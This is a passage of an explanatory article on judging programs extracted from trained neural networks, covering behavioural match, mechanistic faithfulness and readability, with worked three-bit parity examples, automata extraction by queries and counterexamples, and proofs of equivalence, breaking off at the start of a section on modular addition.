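# Judging whether a program extracted from a neural network explains it: behavioural match, faithfulness and readability

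## Networks, extracted programs and the three criteria

An extracted program is a symbolic description derived from a trained neural network and offered as an explanation of it. It may be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, an automaton, a formula or ordinary code. The network itself is a large collection of numbers set by training, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Researchers have tried since the late 1980s to turn such collections into something a person can read. How well a program explains the network depends on three things: whether it gives the network's outputs, whether it reaches them by the network's own steps, and whether a person can follow it. A program can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and it is easy to mistake a good score on one for a good score on another.

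### What a trained network computes

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe the simplest kind, the feedforward network. Each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A common choice of fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(-1) = 0. The kink at zero matters because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without a kink somewhere, a network of many layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

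Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error of its outputs and shifts the weights and biases slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This favours correct outputs, whether or not the network computes them in steps that a person would recognise.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have attention layers. For each position in a text, an attention layer computes how much weight to give other positions and mixes in information from them in those proportions.

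The problem of explaining a network already appears in one that fits on a single line. Take three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each of them 0 or 1, and write s for their sum. The network has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with three units:

h1 = ReLU(s), h2 = ReLU(s-1), h3 = ReLU(s-2)

output = h1 - 2\*h2 + 2\*h3

All the weights into the hidden units are 1, and the biases are 0, -1 and -2. Since s can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, four cases cover everything:

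| s | h1 | h2 | h3 | h1 - 2\*h2 + 2\*h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 - 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 - 4 + 2 = 1 |

The network computes parity: its output is 1 exactly when s is odd. From s = 0 to s = 1, only h1 grows, and the output rises by one. From 1 to 2, h2 also grows, with a weight of -2, so the output falls by one. From 2 to 3, all three units grow, and the output changes by 1 - 2 + 2, so it rises by one again. This network needed no training because anyone can set its ten or so weights by hand. A trained network poses the same problem, but it has far more units, and nobody knows in advance what its weights do.

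### From a network to a program

El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe rule extraction as generating comprehensible hypotheses, written in symbolic logic, from a trained network. A typical rule is "if x1 and not x2 and not x3, then 1". Four such rules, one for each input with an odd sum, would cover the three-bit network completely. Most methods in their review expect inputs and outputs with a few discrete values, so continuous quantities have to be binned first.

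The oldest way to extract a program from a network is as a set of rules or a decision tree. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) describes the basic method for a tree, which is to run the trained network on many inputs, record its outputs, and fit the tree to those outputs instead of to the correct answers. Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry activations forward. According to the review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, they are usually converted into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them at each symbol. *An empirical evaluation of rule extraction from recurrent neural networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studied this approach on networks that had learned the Tomita grammars, a standard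 set of small formal languages. Symbolic regression searches for a short algebraic formula that fits the network's numerical outputs. Decompilation translates the weights of a transformer into RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. In the newest approach, a language model writes the code from examples of the network's behaviour or descriptions of its parts.

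These routes differ in how much of the network they use. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced a classification that reviewers still follow. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then join them together, and eclectic methods mix the two. The classification describes how someone obtained a program. It does not establish how well the program fits the network, so a decompositional program is not necessarily a more accurate account of the network's internal steps. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that decompositional methods assume the activations take discrete values after training. Where this assumption fails, the rules for single units are approximations, and their errors can add up when the method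 joins them. A pedagogical program, on the other hand, may happen to follow the same steps as the network.

It is also possible to start from the other end. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes "top-down" methods, in which researchers propose candidate algorithms for a task and then try to align each of them with the network. The alignment can be automatic and statistically careful, while the proposing remains, in that paper's words, "highly ad hoc". The three-bit network shows why. Anyone who has noticed that it computes parity can think of several programs at once:

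- COUNT computes c = x1 + x2 + x3 and returns c mod 2, the remainder after division by two.
- SEQUENTIAL computes t = x1 xor x2, which is 1 when the two bits differ, and returns t xor x3.
- TABLE computes the row number r = 4\*x1 + 2\*x2 + x3 and returns the entry in row r of a stored table with the eight entries 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

The values c, t and r are intermediate variables, which a program computes between input and output. For the eight possible inputs, they are as follows.

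| x1 x2 x3 | c in COUNT | t in SEQUENTIAL | r in TABLE | output of all three, and of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The last column is the same for all three programs on every possible input, but the earlier columns differ. COUNT has four possible intermediate values, SEQUENTIAL has two and TABLE has eight, and some inputs that share a value in one program have different values in another. For example, COUNT gives 0 0 1 and 0 1 0 the same value, whereas SEQUENTIAL gives them different values of t.

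Of the three programs, COUNT seems the most natural explanation of the network because the sum s appears in the formulas for all three hidden units, although s is only a shorthand in those formulas and no unit divides by two. SEQUENTIAL computes the function as an engineer might build it from standard logic gates. TABLE gives the correct output for every input. These considerations don't test whether a program explains the network. Such a test requires a statement of what a good explanation has to achieve.

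### What each criterion is for

Behavioural match is how often the program and the network give the same output on the same input. All three programs match the three-bit network on all eight inputs. A program that always returns 0 would match on four. Behavioural match is the right measure when the purpose is prediction, meaning that someone wants to know what the network will do or to run the program in its place. It differs from task accuracy, which is how often an output is correct for the task. A program that matches the network perfectly also reproduces any mistakes the network makes.

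Mechanistic faithfulness, or faithfulness, is the degree to which the program's steps correspond to the network's internal steps. Calling COUNT faithful means claiming that something in the activations h1, h2 and h3 corresponds to c, and that the output depends on it as c mod 2 depends on c. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) states this requirement clearly, treating the network as a program in one language and its interpretation as a program in a more readable one. At a minimum, their outputs must agree. Each step of the interpretation should also match what the corresponding network component computes as closely as possible, and replacing the component with that step should barely change the network's output.

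People need faithfulness when they make claims about the inside of a network or act on those claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, mention a developer who uses an explanation of a wrong prediction to find the irrelevant feature that the model relies on. If the explanation is wrong about the feature, the developer repairs the wrong thing. Checking behaviour alone may not prevent this mistake. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two small systems with identical input-output behaviour but different internal organisation. Recordings from a single interior unit can tell them apart in about 17 trials, whereas no number of behavioural trials can.

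Readability is how well a person can follow the program, predict its outputs and use it. It is the criterion for human uses such as checking a network's rules against medical knowledge or explaining a decision to the person it concerns. Unlike the other two criteria, it depends on the reader. Palumbo and colleagues set readability aside as "domain-specific and subjective", and hence hard to formalise. Craven and Shavlik had met the same difficulty in the 1990s, and in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* they counted the nodes and symbols in their decision trees as a substitute. A readable program may also convince people even if it does not describe the network accurately.

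Any one criterion is easy to satisfy alone. A network's own weights, written out as code, match its behaviour perfectly and are perfectly faithful, but for a large network nobody could read the code. A program that always returns 0 is easy to read but doesn't match the behaviour of most networks. An extracted program is useful only if it meets the criteria in combination, and how much of each it needs depends on the use. A bank that wants a simple stand-in for its credit model may not care about hidden units at all. A researcher who claims to have found the algorithm that a network learned is making a claim almost entirely about hidden units.

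Match and faithfulness both come in degrees. Match is a percentage, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness should be graded too. They saw a trend of papers refuting explanation methods by counterexample and thought it unproductive, because any explanation loses information by simplifying and will therefore deviate from the model somewhere. They asked instead for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs.

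### How "fidelity" and "faithfulness" changed their meaning

In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) traces the field to Stephen Gallant's connectionist expert systems of 1988, which used a neural network as the knowledge base and included a routine that extracted logical rules to explain their inferences. Many methods followed in the 1990s, and Andrews and colleagues set the field's standard criteria for quality: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility.

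Zhou gives the usual definitions of four criteria. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity, the older name for behavioural match, is the percentage on which the rules agree with the network. Rules are consistent if the sets extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples in the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. The first three criteria therefore compare only outputs, and the fourth measures length. None of them covers what happens in the hidden units, although many extraction methods of the time examined those units.

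Zhou's own complaint was that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When the network gets an example wrong, a rule that copies the error gains fidelity but loses accuracy, and a rule that gives the right answer does the reverse. Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals. He argued that someone who wants an accurate and comprehensible classifier, and uses the network only to get one, should drop fidelity as a criterion. If the goal is to understand the network, accuracy is the criterion to drop in his view, because rules more accurate than the network "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works".

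The separation is useful and still holds for anyone who evaluates an extracted program. But Zhou describes the goal of understanding as knowledge of the network's "working mechanism", and his criterion for it is fidelity, the agreement of outputs. Schaaf and colleagues reason similarly when they write that higher fidelity makes conclusions drawn from the tree more reliable. That is right for conclusions about outputs, but conclusions about mechanism need a further premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption. It states that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report that existing evaluations assume this. COUNT, SEQUENTIAL and TABLE are a counterexample, since they make the same predictions on every input but reach them by different steps.

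The term "faithful" has a separate history. Jacovi and Goldberg trace "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues and credit Ribeiro and colleagues with reinforcing the term in 2016. The 2016 paper introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near that input. LIME defines unfaithfulness as the gap between the simple model's predictions and the network's in that neighbourhood, so it is measuring fidelity over a small region. Jacovi and Goldberg instead define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Research on mechanisms has since made this definition more exact. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), explanatory faithfulness means that the internal steps of the explanation match the model's own mechanisms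 as well as its input-output behaviour.

That is now the usual sense when the subject is the inside of a network, but the older usage persists, and some authors swap the two words. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness, for explanations that can simulate a model's output, as how well they approximate that output, which is what fidelity meant in 1995. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, uses "fidelity" for the requirement that an explanation reflect the model's true reasoning, and says that the literature often uses "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) uses "fidelity" in the older sense, the approximation of predictions, but lists measures called "faithfulness correlation" and "faithfulness estimation" under it.

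Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness by the model's behaviour on a particular input, and treat "fidelity" and "completeness" as synonyms for it where other authors do. They prove that any two of three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They study explanations that score or select the important input features, not programs, but the result is a reason for caution in judging programs too. El Mekkaoui and colleagues instead use "completeness" for the share of input examples that the rules cover, and Sabbatini and Calegari use it for the extent to which extracted knowledge captures all the relevant information.

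Research on circuits has added one more sense. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) computes a circuit's faithfulness as a ratio:

F = (score of the circuit - score of the corrupted network) / (score of the intact network - score of the corrupted network)

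The score measures performance on the task. In the corrupted network, every connection carries its value from an altered input. To score the circuit, researchers restore the original values of the connections inside it. If the intact network scores 4, the corrupted one 0 and the circuit 3.4, then F = 0.85. Computing F requires changing values inside the network, so it involves more than comparing inputs and outputs. But F measures how much of the output the circuit preserves, not whether a program's steps match the network's. It may not measure even the output reliably. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of equally large circuits in which the one with the better faithfulness score reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

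So a claim like "the extracted program is 95 per cent faithful" is ambiguous unless the reader knows what the author compared. By the definition dating from 1995, COUNT, SEQUENTIAL and TABLE all have 100 per cent fidelity to the three-bit network. Whether any of them is faithful in the mechanistic sense depends on h1, h2 and h3, which none of the comparisons so far has examined.

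## Behavioural match: does the program give the network's outputs?

Behavioural match is a probability, and its value depends on which inputs one asks about. Write N(x) for the network's output on an input x, P(x) for the program's output, and D for a probability distribution over inputs. Then

match = Pr[P(x) = N(x)], with x drawn from D

Researchers estimate this probability by running the program and the network on a test set and counting the agreements.

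### Match and task accuracy

On a classification task, match limits how far the program's accuracy can be from the network's. When the two agree on an input, they are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracies differ by at most 1 - match, the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. If the network is 90% accurate and the match is 95%, the program's accuracy lies between 85% and 95%. At 100% match the two accuracies are equal. Zhou points out that many researchers had found that their extracted rules generalised better than the network, and that raising match to 100% would have made those rules generalise less well.

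A small change to the three-bit network shows the conflict. If we lower the output weight on h3 from 2 to 1, the output becomes h1 - 2\*h2 + h3. This is the same as before when s is 0, 1 or 2, but when s = 3 it is 3 - 4 + 1 = 0, where parity requires 1. COUNT still computes parity correctly on all eight inputs, but it matches the altered network on only seven, or 87.5%. The program "return 1 if exactly one input is 1" matches the altered network on all eight and has a task accuracy of 87.5%. This second program is better for predicting what the altered network will do, even though it gets parity wrong when all three inputs are 1.

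A program can match a network's outputs perfectly even when those outputs are wrong. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted automata with a label on each state from small transformers. One task was to recognise strings made up only of ones. Transformers trained only on valid strings never saw a zero and did not learn that a zero makes a string invalid. On the last ten positions of test strings 100 symbols long, the transformers' accuracy was 0%, but the extracted automata matched their outputs 100% of the time.

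When the output is a number, exact agreement is too strict, and researchers often use the coefficient of determination instead:

R² = 1 - (average of (N(x) - P(x))²) / (variance of N(x))

A perfect copy of the network has an R² of 1, and a program that always returns the network's average output has an R² of 0. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear formula to the outputs of a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The formula matched the network with an R² of 0.9186. The network scored 0.87 against the true costs, but the formula scored only 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78.

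Part of this result is to be expected, since no linear copy of a network can have a smaller squared error on the training data than a direct least-squares fit. The drop can be this large because the network's error and the formula's error in copying it can add up. The network leaves 13% of the variance in costs unexplained, which is a typical error of about 0.36 standard deviations. The formula misses the network by 8% of the variance, or about 0.28 standard deviations if the network's outputs vary as much as the costs do. If the two errors are perfectly correlated, they add up to 0.64 standard deviations, so a formula with this match could leave as much as 41% of the variance in costs unexplained (0.64 squared). Eshbaugh's left 33%. The figure of 0.92 shows how well the formula predicts the network, but it is a poor guide to how well the formula predicts costs.

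### Ways of measuring agreement

A plain percentage can be misleading when one output is much more common than the others. If a network outputs "no" on 95% of inputs, a program that always returns "no" has a match of 95%, although it never identifies a "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (match - chance match) / (1 - chance match)

Chance match is the agreement expected if the program and the network gave each answer as often as they do now, but independently of each other. For the constant program it is 0.95 \* 1 + 0.05 \* 0 = 0.95, so kappa is 0. A second program returns "no" on 95% of inputs, like the network, and matches the network on 97%. Its chance match is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is 0.065 / 0.095, or about 0.68. Separate match rates for each of the network's outputs are often easier to interpret. The constant program matches none of the network's "yes" outputs,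 and the second program matches 70% of them.

Many networks give a probability to each possible answer, and comparing only the top answers discards most of that information. If the network gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the program gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the top answers agree, although the program is much less certain. A network with 0.51 and 0.49 and a program with 0.49 and 0.51 disagree on the top answer, although their probabilities are nearly identical. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the full distributions differ. For distributions p and q with average m, it is the mean of two sums over all answers, one of p\*log2(p/m) and the other of q\*log2(q/m). It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the first example it is about 0.09, and in the second about 0.0003. Someone who wants to use the program's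 confidence needs a low divergence, but agreement on the top answer is enough for someone who only needs the network's decision.

When the output is a sequence, agreement can be measured per position or per whole sequence. If a program matches a language model on 99% of tokens (the units of text that the model outputs), and the mismatches are independent, it matches an entire run of 50 tokens with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. To match 99% of whole runs, it would need to match about 99.98% of tokens. Real mismatches are rarely independent. If they all fall in the same 1% of sequences, the other 99% match completely. Agreement also depends on whether the program is given the network's earlier tokens or continues from its own. If it continues from its own, the program and the network have different inputs after the first mismatch.

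Adriaensen and Maene report two measures for their automata, the match on the last ten positions and the average length before the first mismatch. The two can give very different results. For bracket strings nested at most two deep, the extracted automata matched the transformers on all of the last ten positions, yet the first mismatch came on average after about 45 of the 100 symbols. Adriaensen and Maene also criticise sequence accuracy, a common measure of whether a network has learned a language. It treats a string as rejected once the network marks any symbol as invalid, so the network's later outputs don't affect the score. A network can therefore have perfect sequence accuracy despite having learned a different language.

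### What a number of tests establishes

If the program and the network differ on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that they agree on all of n independent random tests is (1 - p)^n. For n = 1,000, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.003, so a researcher who finds no mismatch in 1,000 tests can conclude with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 0.3%. In general, the upper bound after n tests without a mismatch is close to 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million such tests. If the program and the network agree on 950 of 1,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is roughly 95% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points.

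These calculations assume that nobody used the test inputs to build the program. A decision tree can match the network better on the examples used to build it than on new ones. The bound also doesn't determine how close a match is enough. Researchers must decide that whenever they search for a shorter program. For example, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a small part of a transformer's RASP translation that is enough to reproduce the transformer's behaviour.

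Above all, the bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. COUNT and the altered three-bit network differ on one input, 1 1 1, and their match depends entirely on how often it comes up:

| probability that each bit is 1 | probability of 1 1 1 | match between COUNT and the altered network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 27.1% |

In the first row, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing 1 1 1. If they miss it, a researcher could report a perfect score for a program that fails on most inputs in the last row.

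### Match outside the training distribution

The distribution matters most when researchers test a simplified network on the same data they used to simplify it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the transformer has to use attention to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It compares each position's query vector with the key vectors of the positions it can look back to, and gives the most attention to the best matches. Researchers often try to understand such a mechanism by compressing these vectors to a few dimensions or sorting them into clusters. Friedman and colleagues put the compressed vectors back into the network and compared its predictions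 with the original's.

With four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose bracket structure had appeared in training. On unseen structures, it often differed from the original, which still made almost no mistakes. The compression kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed on harder strings. A version with eight dimensions did poorly on some strings with brackets at depths 11 and 12, though the original handled those strings correctly.

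A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues simplified a network by giving all the attention to the best-fitting key, a change that does not depend on any data. The simplified network matched the original well on every test set except the one with deeper nesting. On that set the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified network did slightly better, so using it to predict the original's accuracy would have given an overestimate.

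The problem also appeared in four-layer transformers that completed computer code. Networks trained on Java agreed with their simplified versions more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for repeated names, where simplifying one attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on an unseen language. There was no such gap for more deeply nested Java, possibly because human-written code contains other cues to which bracket comes next. Friedman and colleagues used small networks and simplified one component at a time, so we can't tell from their results how large the gap would be for a program that replaces a whole language model.

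Compression usually keeps the directions in which activations vary most, so it can lose information that matters. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of this in a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping the top two directions was enough for the network to identify the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance with fewer than four. A test set made up mostly of easy cases would not have shown this loss.

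A program's usefulness can change even when its match with the network stays the same. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear formula to the network. The match was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth, but fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth. In the middle range, the formula predicted prices much worse than the network did, and its root mean squared error was 0.199 higher. In the richest tenth, the formula's error was 0.086 lower than the network's, because the network's own error rose to 0.927 from 0.519 in the middle range.

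### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests often miss inputs that need several unlikely things to happen together. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes the case of the Neural GPU, a network from 2015 that did binary arithmetic on random numbers 100 times longer than those in its training. Later tests found that it failed on long carries and on numbers with repeated digits. In binary addition, a carry passes through a place when exactly one of the two digits there is 1, which has a probability of one half for random numbers. The chance of a carry passing through 30 given places is therefore about one in a billion. A tester can write down such a sum directly, but first needs a reason to suspect a problem with carries.

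In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) found a systematic way to search for mismatches. They started from L\*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton by querying a teacher. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query requests a string on which a proposed automaton is wrong, if there is one. Running a trained network on a string answers a membership query, but equivalence queries are hard to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check.

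Weiss and colleagues therefore built a second automaton from the network's activations. They divided the activation space into regions, treated each region as a state, and used sample strings to find which region each symbol leads to. They then went through both automata in parallel, starting with the shortest strings. When the two disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it. If the L\* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample, and L\* used it to revise that automaton. If the second automaton was wrong, the regions were too coarse, so they split one. Because the network confirms each counterexample, the search never returns a false one.

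They compared this directed search with random sampling on two networks that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. For one network, random sampling produced an automaton that handled two levels of nesting and matched the network on 87.12% of its training strings. The directed search produced one that handled eight levels and matched the network on 99.98%. For the other network, the directed search raised the match from 94.19% to 99.98%.

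The search also exposed errors in the networks themselves. One network, trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses, had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues report that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

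The search ends when the two automata agree, but Weiss and colleagues point out that both may be wrong about the network. The method recovered the exact target language in 36 of 54 runs on random languages, but in one run it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. It also works badly on networks that have learned something irregular, because L\* adds states to account for every exception. For the e-mail network, it proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random, and then ran out of time.

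Later work has improved the search and extended it to other networks. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) treated the network as a black box and used the current automaton to guide their choice of test strings. They found counterexamples to automata produced by other extraction methods. The 2023 TAYSIR competition, described in *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), asked participants to extract simpler models from trained recurrent networks and transformers. For the competition, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) used L\* and a related algorithm, KV, which let them stop early when no finite automaton could describe the network's behaviour.

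Transformers don't pass a state from each symbol to the next, so it is unclear what should count as one. Adriaensen and Maene used the activations just before the output layer. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) takes a less direct route. As Adriaensen and Maene describe it, the method first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from that network. Mismatches from the two steps can add up, so if each step has a 98% match, the automaton is only certain to match the transformer on 96% of inputs.

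Adriaensen and Maene's parity results show how a search that begins with short strings can miss mismatches on longer ones. Their transformers learned parity up to about the training length of 32 symbols but not beyond it. In two of three runs, the method still returned the correct parity automaton because it had found no mismatch among the strings it checked. On the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings, the extracted automata matched the transformers only 49.6% of the time on average, about the same as guessing.

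### Exhaustive checks and proofs

If the set of possible inputs is small enough, one can test them all. Eight tests show whether a program matches the three-bit network on every input, though not whether the two use the same steps. The result is certain for the inputs in the set, but the number of tests doubles with each added bit. Thirty bits give about a billion inputs, which is feasible for a small network, whereas a hundred bits give about 10^30, which is too many to test.

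A constraint solver can sometimes check every input in a set that is too large to enumerate, including a set of continuous inputs. One writes the network and the program as equations and inequalities and adds the condition that their outputs differ. The solver then searches for an input that satisfies all of these constraints, and either returns a counterexample or proves that the set contains none. Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or doesn't, so k units can create up to 2^k cases. The three-bit network has three units, which could give eight cases, but h3 can be positive only if h2 is, and h2 only if h1 is, which leaves four. Good solvers rule out many cases in this way, but the amount of computation can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. A solver that uses exact arithmetic may also miss differences caused by rounding when the network runs on a computer.

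Neither approach covers inputs of unlimited length. For two finite automata, testing every string up to a certain length is enough, because automata with m and n states that differ at all must differ on some string of at most m + n - 2 symbols. For example, two five-state automata that read zeros and ones are equivalent if they agree on all 511 strings of up to eight symbols. In principle this also applies to recurrent networks, which have finitely many states because a computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits. But a network with 50 activations of 32 bits each has up to 2^1600 states, and nobody can test every string up to a length that large.

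No general rule gives a sufficient length when external memory is unlimited. Papazov and colleagues trained small neural controllers that read one cell of an unbounded grid at a time, write a symbol and move to another cell. The controllers learned from traces of hand-written algorithms, which showed what the algorithm read and did but not its internal states. After training on sums of numbers with at most three digits, several controllers could add numbers with 5,000 digits. One such sum takes 50,070,010 steps, and every step must be correct. If errors were independent, a controller could make at most about 1.4 errors per 100 million steps to have an even chance of completing the sum correctly.

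Papazov and colleagues do not accept this as proof. They show that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute a length such that agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on every input. They also built a faulty controller for binary addition that behaves exactly like the correct algorithm on every sum within the training lengths, and so would pass an exhaustive check up to three digits, but stops too early on some longer sums. It has only 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct algorithm.

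Papazov and colleagues extracted a finite controller from the trained one to get a result for all lengths. In one version of the method, they ran the neural controller on random inputs, grouped nearby hidden states, and merged groups until each symbol led from a given group to only one group. They then matched the extracted controller's states with the stages of the hand-written algorithm. The match holds at the start, and every permitted step preserves it and produces the same action, so by induction the extracted controller and the algorithm agree on inputs of any length. Eight such proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and a controller that can simulate any binary-input Turing machine (an abstract computer with unlimited memory). OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs. The researchers verified the arguments, and a separate program checks the finite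 list of transitions.

These proofs compare the extracted controller with the hand-written algorithm, so they establish its accuracy on the task. Whether it also matches the neural controller depends on the assumption that no additional run would change how the hidden states group together. In one example the grouping stopped changing after 23 runs, but this is still evidence from a sample.

For controllers whose hidden state is a set of probabilities, the more precise assumption is that the hidden state stays within a distance ε of the exact state it stands for, and that the score of the correct action leads all others by more than ε + 2ρ, where ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. For example, if ε is 0.1 and ρ is 0.001, a lead of more than 0.102 is enough. Both conditions must hold on every valid input, however long. Papazov and colleagues support the assumption with experiments,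 but a complete proof of match would have to derive it from the controller's weights.

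## Why the same outputs can come from different computations

Many algorithms can compute the same function, and output tests give information only about the function. A perfect behavioural match, even a proven one, therefore does not show which of those algorithms the network uses.

A second network for three-bit parity makes the point concrete:

t = ReLU(x1 + x2) - 2\*ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

output = ReLU(t + x3) - 2\*ReLU(t + x3 - 1)

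This second network implements SEQUENTIAL with two hidden layers of ReLU units. The first layer computes t, which is x1 xor x2, and the second combines t with x3 in the same way. Its outputs match the original network's on all eight inputs. But every hidden unit in the original network starts from the sum of all three bits, which no unit in the second network computes. A method that uses only outputs receives the same eight numbers from both networks, so it must give both the same explanation.

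The argument depends on which inputs are allowed. If inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the two networks compute different functions. For example, the input (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) gives 0 in the original network and 1 in the second. But allowing more inputs doesn't always reveal a difference in computation. Suppose we add two units to the original network that both compute ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1), with output weights of 1 and -1. Their contributions cancel on every input, so no output test can detect them, even though the network now also computes whether x1 and x2 are both 1.

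Cognitive scientists have long made the same distinction about models of the mind. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) explains that Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. One of the paper's examples is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still predicts those choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests it doesn't rely on the instructions' meaning.

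Pylyshyn's strong equivalence requires two systems to share basic operations, which is too strict for extracted programs. COUNT takes a remainder after division, for example, but no unit in the three-bit network divides. Richardson and colleagues set the standard aside for a similar reason when comparing brains and computers. A looser correspondence has to replace it, and how loose it is can decide whether two networks count as using the same algorithm.

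### Modular addition: one task, two algorithms

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p - 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers on a circle, with a at the angle w\*a, where w is a multiple of 360°/59. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that such a network adds the two angles, as on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues found this Clock algorithm in a network with ordinary attention, but a network with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they named Pizza.

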